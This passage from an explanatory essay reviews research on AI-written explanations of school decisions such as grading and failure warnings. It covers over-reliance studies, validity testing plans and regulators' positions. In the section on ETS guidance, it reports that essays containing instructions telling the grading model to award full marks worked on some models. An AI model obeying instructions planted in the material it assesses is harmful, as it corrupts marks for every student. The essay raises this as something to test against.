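Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, tested whether explanations improved trainee teachers' judgement. Their software uses a pupil's test answers to estimate which skills the pupil has mastered, then shows the evidence for each estimate and what would have changed it. In a single session with 21 trainees, the researchers found some evidence, which they call preliminary, that the explanations reduced errors in assessing pupils and encouraged reasoning from evidence instead of scores. Nobody yet knows whether the trainees would judge their own pupils better a term later. *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, a review of 22 studies, found that explanations which met technical standards were not necessarily usable in teaching.

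Before building the software, Wei and colleagues interviewed seven working teachers. All seven wanted to know the reasons behind an AI's assessment, and six said they would challenge it if it conflicted with their own. Such intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. The Greek teachers, for example, distrusted AI but left much of its harshness in place. One of the seven said they would rely on their own judgement unless the explanation was convincing, but this would not protect them from a convincing explanation that is wrong.

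### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

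| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it for wrong ones, although participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what participants already believed.

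Two other results are more worrying for a student who might want to contest a decision. Without sources, participants rated the justification for wrong answers about as highly as that for right ones, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. When Theta was wrong, an explanation reduced the share of participants who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. A challenge usually begins with a follow-up question. If Jonas's parents receive a fluent letter about algebra, they may never ask to see the record of his help-desk visits.

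Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation followed the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with population figures that put the share at about half. A well-written false letter would not contain such a contradiction. Bad advice can also lead people to give up a correct answer. In a game theory exercise in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a learner replaced a correct answer after a language model made an incorrect suggestion.

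Longer explanations may make this worse. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones did, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, guessing would pick the right one 50% of the time. The chance that people were more confident in the right answer was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was.

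Wording that matched the models' certainty did help. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants could. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where phrases such as "I am not sure" matched those probabilities, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely. The models were old, but the result is about how people respond to the wording, and it suggests that Jonas's letter should state the 54% prominently instead of adding another paragraph about why he may fail.

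Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test, with answers from GPT-5. They chose the questions so that 60% of GPT-5's answers were right. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones and got 48.5% of the questions right overall. Another group, who also saw GPT-5's explanations, corrected 47.5% of the wrong answers, still less than half, and got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with GPT-5's 60%.

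On visual puzzles, explanations brought no such benefit. In a separate experiment, 27 people first solved the puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of support depends on the task. One likely reason is that readers can check the argument for themselves in some tasks but not in others. A logic question contains everything they need to check it. A student with an essay and the marking criteria can check at least some of the reasons for a grade. Jonas can check the number of visits in his letter, if he remembers them, but he cannot check how much they added to the model's estimate.

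### What changes when the decision is real

Experiments with volunteers may underestimate how many errors real students would notice in facts about themselves. A volunteer who reads that "you" may fail digital signal processing is paid to take part and faces no consequences from the prediction. Jonas has more reason to look for mistakes because he has to go to a different mathematics class on Monday. He also knows things that no volunteer could know, such as that three of his visits were only to return a calculator.

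Reports from real courses suggest that students do care about the difference. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students accepted an AI grader for practice but wanted a person to check grades that counted. Staff on their course already checked marks from similar software during exams, which may have shaped this view. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* also said students did not passively accept AI feedback.

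But noticing an error is only part of contesting a decision. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could reject Theta's answer by choosing the other one. Jonas would have to tell his head of year that the school is wrong, perhaps while hoping for a good reference from the same person. His parents may not speak the school's language well or may have had bad experiences with officials. A student who finds a letter unconvincing may still say nothing, and a questionnaire about trust in explanations can't predict whether that will happen.

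Bad news may also affect how people read. Jonas might stop at the words "risk of failing" and miss the explanation of the threshold, or he might decide there is no point in revising. A role-play about someone else's course won't cause that much distress, and researchers can't ethically cause it for an experiment.

Most of the volunteers were also much older than Jonas. Swamy and colleagues accepted only adults, and the average age in Asher and colleagues' experiment was 40. Swamy and colleagues used formulas based on features such as word and sentence length to test how readable their explanations were. "The threshold is 50%" would score well on such a formula, but a fourteen-year-old might still mistake 50% for a mark.

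Even adults differ in how they respond to AI. In the experiment on judging tutors' praise, Chen and colleagues found that, when shown no reasons, people recruited online followed 76% of GPT-4's wrong verdicts, compared with 66% for trained tutors. But the online group was slightly more accurate across the whole experiment, because GPT-4 was usually right. A school that used the online group to predict its own staff's behaviour would have overestimated both how often staff followed wrong verdicts and how accurate they were overall.

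Chen and colleagues warn that busy teachers working late at night might follow the AI without reading its reasons carefully. They also arranged for the first five AI verdicts to be correct so that participants would not lose confidence early on. A real family might find an error in the first letter and distrust every later one, or receive six accurate letters and stop checking. Most of these experiments involved only one session, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

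### Why start with volunteers anyway?

Low-risk studies are still necessary. Researchers deliberately gave people wrong answers and found that explanations can increase agreement with those answers. To learn the same thing from real placements, a school would have to wait for its software to make mistakes, identify them, and find out which families had believed them, while some students spent months in the wrong class.

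Volunteers are also good at revealing basic failures. If most adults with plenty of time and nothing at stake misunderstand the threshold in Jonas's letter, there is little reason to expect a worried sixteen-year-old to do better. The school can rewrite the letter and test it again within days. A good result is less informative, because someone who is younger, upset or afraid to complain may respond to the letter differently. A bad result can also mislead, since real students sometimes know facts that volunteers don't.

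Researchers can close part of this gap by asking volunteers whether Jonas has grounds to contest his placement, rather than which letter they prefer. Each volunteer would receive his record, including a note about the borrowed calculator, and either the accurate letter or the one about algebra. The volunteers could be consenting sixteen-year-olds and parents from another school, and the researchers could repeat the exercise with new cases over a term. Nobody's class would depend on the answers, but the study would measure whether readers can use the letter to find a mistake, which is much closer to what Jonas needs from it than a preference is.

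## What should be validated before explanations are used for real decisions?

Volunteers can show a school whether its letters are usable, but a clear and faithful letter has limited value if the decision behind it is wrong. A school should therefore test its decisions before its explanations.

### A warning system with 93% accuracy

Kieser and colleagues describe a hypothetical early warning system and its results for 1,000 students who have since taken their final physics exam.

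| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to fail | 30 | 50 |
| Predicted to pass | 20 | 900 |

The system was right about 930 of the 1,000 students, so its accuracy was 93%. But it flagged only 30 of the 50 students who failed (60%), and only 30 of the 80 students it flagged went on to fail (37.5%). A system that predicted a pass for everyone would be 95% accurate but would flag none of the students who failed.

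If a language model wrote a perfectly faithful letter to each flagged student, 50 of the 80 letters would explain a false alarm. Some of those students might use the letter to contest the flag, but a faithful explanation would not make the flag correct. The 20 students the system missed would get no letter.

A faithful letter can also repeat a wrong number. Suppose this system flags students at a predicted risk of 50% or above, as Jonas's school does. If its percentages were right, at least half of the flagged students would fail. Only 37.5% did, so the percentages are too high. To find such errors, a school has to check calibration, meaning whether about 54 of every 100 students with a predicted risk of 54% fail.

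Kieser and colleagues note that 37.5% is an average, while a teacher needs to know how uncertain the prediction is for a particular student. One way to estimate this is to run several models and compare their results. If five models' estimates for Jonas fall between 52% and 56%, the prediction is fairly stable, although all five could rely on the same error in his record. If they range from 30% to 75%, his head of year has little reason to move him, and his letter should give that range. Kieser and colleagues argue that AI systems should generally avoid high-impact decisions when the uncertainty is large, and that teachers should look more closely at students whose predicted pass is doubtful.

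They recommend choosing a warning system by the share of failing students it catches instead of by its accuracy, but warn against relying on any single measure, because a school could catch every failing student by flagging everyone.

### From an answer to a decision

Exam researchers organise this kind of evidence in a validity argument, which lists every step between a student's answer and the use of the result, and requires separate evidence for each step. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, reproduces a five-step version by Shaw and Crisp. The table applies it to a history exam that decides whether Jonas can take an advanced course.

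| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| From task to skill | Do the questions require students to explain causes, or only to remember dates? |
| From answer to mark | Does the mark depend on the quality of the explanation? |
| From mark to syllabus | Would Jonas have done about as well on other questions from the same syllabus? |
| From syllabus to wider ability | Does the mark indicate how well he handles history beyond the syllabus? |
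| From mark to decision | Do students with this mark cope with the advanced course? |

Strong evidence for one step does not make up for a gap at another. Examiners might agree perfectly on the marks for an exam that only tests dates, but those marks would still be a poor basis for choosing students for an advanced course.

An explanation adds three claims to the argument: that the stated reasons produced the decision, that Jonas understands them, and that he can use them to contest the decision or do better. Each also needs its own evidence. A teacher's approval of the letter, for example, is weak evidence for all three.

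### What testing bodies ask for

The American standards that underlie much of this work date from 2014, before language models could mark essays. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the next edition to cover AI and automation. Meanwhile, testing organisations have written their own guidance.

The most detailed guidance is *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS (2025). They conclude that generative AI needs more evidence than older scoring software, because nobody can trace how it reaches a score and the score may change from one run to the next. They ask organisations to record why they chose a model and how they worded the prompt. They also want experts to examine answers at every score level,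 as well as unusual ones, such as an answer that tells the model to award full marks. Such instructions worked on some of the models they tried.

Casabianca and colleagues also want experts to compare the model's stated reasoning with their own notes on the same answers. This comparison can reveal that a model is rewarding the wrong things, but it can't show that the stated reasoning produced the score. Showing that requires deletion tests or similar changes to the input.

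Williamson adds that more evidence is needed when the stakes are higher or the AI has more influence on the result. Agreement with human marks is not enough, and evidence from one qualification does not justify using the same system for another. The working paper also warns that methods for explaining AI marks can produce misleading explanations.

Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, another ETS publication, asks developers to state which definition of fairness they are using. The choice matters because a system can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Suppose half of the 1,000 students in the physics example are English learners, and that 40 of them fail, compared with 10 of the others. The system catches 60% of the failing students in each group and wrongly flags about 5% of the passing students in each, so it treats the groups equally when students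 with the same exam result are compared. But it flags 48 English learners, of whom 24 fail, and 32 other students, of whom 6 fail. A flag is therefore right 50% of the time for English learners and 19% of the time for the others. When groups fail at different rates, an imperfect system generally can't be equal in both ways, so a school has to decide in advance which kind of equality it needs and explain why.

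### An order of tests

The tests below apply these ideas to explanations. Cheap tests that affect nobody come first, and students receive the letters only in the last test. A school can run these tests before the AI Act's postponed duties take effect.

| Test | Question | Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Are the decisions good enough to explain? | Share of failing students caught, share of flags that are right, calibration | The model misses a limit or does no better than a simple rule |
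| Faithfulness | Do the letters give the reasons that produced the decision? | Letters with a false or missing reason, found by comparison with the SHAP table; reruns of the model with changed inputs to test the table itself | Too many letters are wrong, or the table describes the model badly |
| Group differences | Do some students get worse decisions or letters? | The same measures for each group, and prompts with protected attributes disclosed, withheld and swapped | A group misses a limit, or a label alone changes the reasons |
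| Expert pedagogical review | Are the letters correct, suitable and useful? | Yes-or-no questions and planted errors | Reviewers reject too many letters or miss too many planted errors |
| Low-risk user study | Can readers find a mistake with the letter's help? | Share who judge correctly whether an invented student has grounds for a challenge | Too few succeed, or a template works better |
| Trial run | Does the system work on this year's students? | The earlier measures on live data, with all output hidden from students and from the staff who decide | Results are clearly worse than on past records |
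| Limited use | Do wrong decisions get corrected? | Challenges, corrections, and independent checks of cases that nobody challenged | Too many false reasons reach students, or one deters a justified challenge |

Each test can miss failures that a later one reveals. Past records can show that the model flags the wrong students, but they contain no letters to check. Comparing a letter with the SHAP table would reveal that it left out Jonas's help-desk visits, but not that its advice was useless. His teacher would notice the useless advice, but might not guess that a fourteen-year-old would mistake the 50% threshold for a mark. Volunteers of that age could reveal the misunderstanding, but they would be reading cases that researchers had prepared. If the help desk started recording calculator returns as visits this September, the error would first appear in the trial run. Only limited use can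 show whether a student who finds an error dares to report it.

Staff must not see the flags during the trial run. If they did, they might help the flagged students, some of whom would then pass, making correct flags look like false alarms. The school should continue its usual support throughout and agree in advance who will step in if the hidden output suggests a student is in serious trouble. The model can mark essays alongside the examiners without either affecting the other.

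Limited use should begin with decisions that the school can reverse quickly. The number of challenges is a poor measure of success, because a convincing false reason can stop a student from challenging a decision. The school therefore also needs an independent reviewer to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged cases. To test whether the language model adds anything useful, the school could randomly assign students to receive either a narrative written by the model or a template, both checked for accuracy, and compare how many justified challenges each group makes.

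None of these measures shows whether the remedial class itself helps, which needs a separate comparison.

### A plan for 10,000 letters

Suppose an online college with 60,000 students expects to flag 10,000 of them a year. Each flagged student has to replace one ordinary course with a support course, and a language model uses the student's SHAP table to write the letter explaining the decision. The limits below are illustrative. A real college would have to set its own with staff and students before seeing any results.

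| Test | Sample | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 60,000 past records that the model has not seen | At least 70% of failing students caught; at least 60% of flags right |
| Faithfulness | 775 letters written from past records | No more than 3 with a false reason |
| Group differences | 390 letters for each group | No more than 3 with a false reason in any group |
| Expert pedagogical review | 300 letters, plus 100 with planted errors | No more than 5 of the 300 with wrong content or harmful advice; at least 80 planted errors found |
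| Low-risk user study | 200 students from another college | At least 170 judge correctly whether there are grounds for a challenge |
| Trial run | One term, all current students; 775 letters checked | Share of correct flags no more than 5 percentage points below past records; no more than 3 false reasons |
| Limited use | 500 students, who can leave the support course within two weeks | No more than 1 false reason reaches a student; none deters a justified challenge |

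The first limit would still allow 4,000 false alarms among 10,000 flags. The college might accept this for a useful course that students can leave, but probably not for one that delays graduation.

If the college checks 300 letters and finds no false reasons, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the rate of false reasons at 1%. But a system that gives a false reason in 0.2% of its letters would pass this test only 55% of the time. If the college instead checks 775 letters and allows up to 3 with false reasons, the upper limit is still 1%, and the same system passes 93% of the time. The college has to fix both numbers beforehand, because the 1% limit would no longer hold if it kept adding letters until the result looked good.

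If the checkers find only 90 of 100 planted false reasons, they have to check about 860 letters (775 divided by 0.9). At five minutes a letter, this would take about 72 hours.

Each group needs its own sample. If a group's 390 letters contain no more than 3 false reasons, the upper limit on its error rate is 2%. To compare groups, the college would need many more letters, about 2,300 per group to reliably detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. Software can check that many, provided the college has tested it on planted errors too.

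The user study is less precise. If 170 of the 200 participants judge the case correctly, the true share is probably between 79% and 89%. If one false reason appears in 500 letters during limited use, the upper limit for the true rate is again about 1%.

A small school that sends 80 letters a year has too few for a sample of 775, but a member of staff can compare every letter with its table in a day.

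### When a false reason costs more

A limit of 1% means that up to 100 of the 10,000 letters could give a false reason. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences. Suppose that 1 in 10 students who receive a false reason would otherwise have won a challenge, but now lose it or never make it. The college can then work backwards from the number of such losses it is prepared to accept:

highest acceptable error rate = accepted losses per year ÷ (letters per year × chance that a false reason causes a loss)

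| What the student loses | Accepted losses | False letters allowed per 10,000 | Limit | Clean letters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in the wrong course | 10 a year | 100 | 1% | 300 |
| A term of progress towards a degree | 1 a year | 10 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Their place at the college | 1 in ten years | 1 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

These numbers are also illustrative, and the 1 in 10 is a guess that the college could replace with evidence from limited use. But they show that testing can be impractical. For dismissals, the college would need 30,000 clean letters, three times as many as it sends in a year. It would be less work to check every letter against the student's file, or to use a template whose few sentences someone has already checked.

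### After an update

Test results apply only to the system the college tested. Casabianca and colleagues point out that companies offering language models online replace old versions and eventually withdraw them, and that the customer doesn't control when. Even an unchanged model can give the same answer different scores. When the researchers set GPT-4 and a specially trained Llama model to their least random setting and scored the same answers repeatedly, Llama gave identical scores each time, but GPT-4 did not.

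They recommend scoring a fixed set of answers again in every scoring period. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their scores means the model has changed. The college could do the same with a fixed set of student records. It should also have the model write several letters from each record. If two letters from the same SHAP table give different main reasons, at least one is wrong.

How much validation to repeat depends on what changed. If the college retrains the predictive model or moves the threshold, it has to start again with decision accuracy. A new language model or prompt changes only the letters, so testing can restart with faithfulness. Changes that reviewers or volunteers asked for also need this testing, because a friendlier prompt may also reverse a reason in the letter.

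If developers adjust a prompt until it passes on a fixed set of records, it may work only on those records, so the college should keep other records that the developers never see. A fixed set also can't show whether this year's students differ from last year's, so the college needs a fresh sample every term.

Sometimes a check finds an error after thousands of letters have gone out. Williamson asks whether one unjustifiable AI mark, whose cause nobody can satisfactorily explain, would require re-marking every answer. A sensible rule for the college is to recheck everything the same fault could have affected. If the software recorded missing attendance data as zero, staff can find those students and correct their letters. If nobody can find the cause, staff have to recheck every letter. Either way, they need to have kept each student's inputs, the model versions, the prompt and the letter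 itself.

### Trust measures designed with educators

A college also has to decide what its reviewers should look for. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) worked this out with learning engineers, data scientists who build educational software. Their project was a digital textbook for adults, with a chatbot that helps students revise their summaries of what they have read.

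The researchers began with 27 possible measures from research on AI and education. After talking with three learning engineers, they settled on 20 measures in five groups: truthfulness, diplomacy (not agreeing with a student's false claims), disposition (staying helpful and on topic), learning methods and response quality. For many of these measures, software splits the chatbot's response into separate claims and compares each one with the textbook passage and the conversation. It labels a claim as misinformation if it contradicts the passage, and as a hallucination if the passage neither supports nor contradicts it.

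This method could help find unsupported claims, a problem that accuracy scores for narratives do not solve. If the software compared Jonas's letter with his SHAP table, it should flag the claim about gaps in algebra, because nothing in the table supports it. Coscia and colleagues did not test the method on such letters. It might also flag harmless advice, so someone would have to review the results.

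To test the measures, 12 learning engineers chose the better chatbot response in each of 30 pairs. The responses were produced with five different prompts, and the engineers saw the measures for half of the pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.40 without the measures and 0.49 with them. Both figures are below 0.67, the usual minimum for reliable ratings. Agreement may have risen just because the engineers followed the same flags, whether or not the flags were right.

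The prompt the engineers chose most often also had the most violations. Without the measures, they chose its responses 50 times, compared with 38 for the prompt with the fewest violations. With the measures visible, the two prompts tied at 43. Many engineers looked at the measures only when they could not decide, and some ignored those that seemed unrelated to the instructions for judging. Several stopped trusting a measure after disagreeing with one of its results.

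A college shouldn't adopt the list unchanged. The group dropped privacy, safety and robustness (whether the software still works when the input is messy), partly because the users were adults and partly because these measures depend more on the choice of model than on the prompt. A letter to a sixteen-year-old that draws on a school record needs to be checked for all three. The participants were also software specialists, so teachers and students might have chosen different measures.

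### Three positions on use

Supporters of validated use would let language models explain consequential decisions after tests like these, with a person responsible for each decision. Kieser and colleagues argue that people should make the final decision when the stakes are high. The e-Assessment Association, an industry group, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that the question is now how to build the evidence and governance for AI in assessment, rather than whether it belongs there. Williamson is more cautious but accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking in the right conditions.

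The main weakness of this position is that it relies on people who often miss errors. A head of year who signs 200 letters in an afternoon is responsible for them, but may not have noticed their errors. The tests are also expensive. Williamson expects AI to be more practical where organisations use it repeatedly for similar tasks and students, because they can justify the cost of gathering evidence. This favours exam boards and large colleges over single schools.

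Others would avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to understand without an AI-written explanation. A points system might add two points for a midterm mark below 50 and one for handing in less than 80% of homework, and flag every student with three points. The rule would then fully explain each flag. Kieser and colleagues say simpler models generally predict less well, but a slightly less accurate system may be worth choosing if people can understand its results better. If a points system caught 28 of the 50 failing physics students instead of 30, with no more false alarms, the school would have to weigh missing two more students against having exact reasons for every flag.

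Simpler software sometimes performs at least as well as generative AI. Casabianca and colleagues used three tests to compare GPT-4 with e-rater, an older ETS program that scores essays from features such as grammar and organisation. They measured agreement with human ratings using a form of kappa that gives more weight to large differences.

| Test | e-rater | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, for graduate school applicants | 0.88 | 0.76 |
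| Praxis Core, for trainee teachers | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| TOEFL, for learners of English | 0.60 | 0.55 |

ETS owns e-rater. The version of GPT-4 tested is now very old and was given no example scores, so a current model might do better. Experts can trace an e-rater score to its features, but a student who learns that "organisation" contributed 0.4 points may still not understand the score. A simple rule can also be clear but unfair, as the one behind England's 2020 grades was.

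The strictest position is to allow no generative explanations of high-stakes decisions. The nearest official policy concerns marking. Ofqual (2024) updated its policy on AI in July 2026, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* quotes it as saying that the regulatory approach "remains the same", so AI still can't be the sole marker. Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, argues in the education magazine Tes that students legitimately expect trained examiners to judge their exam work. He also told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026).

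These arguments are against letting AI decide, and they don't rule out using it to put an examiner's own notes into clear prose. The case against generative explanations is that a convincing false reason can stop a student from challenging a decision. A template or a short note from the person who decided carries less of that risk. But a ban on generative explanations wouldn't correct any wrong flags, and it would leave some students with a bare list of numbers or a hurried sentence. People also make mistakes when they explain decisions.

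For risk predictions, a simple model or a template is the better starting point, and a school should have to show that a generated narrative helps students more before using one. No template can discuss an essay's argument about the First World War, so for essay marks a language model could help an examiner who has already read the essay and recorded a mark and reasons. For dismissals and misconduct findings, the most convincing position is the strictest one, that the people who made the decision should write the reasons themselves. A college makes too few of these decisions to show by sampling that false reasons are rare enough.
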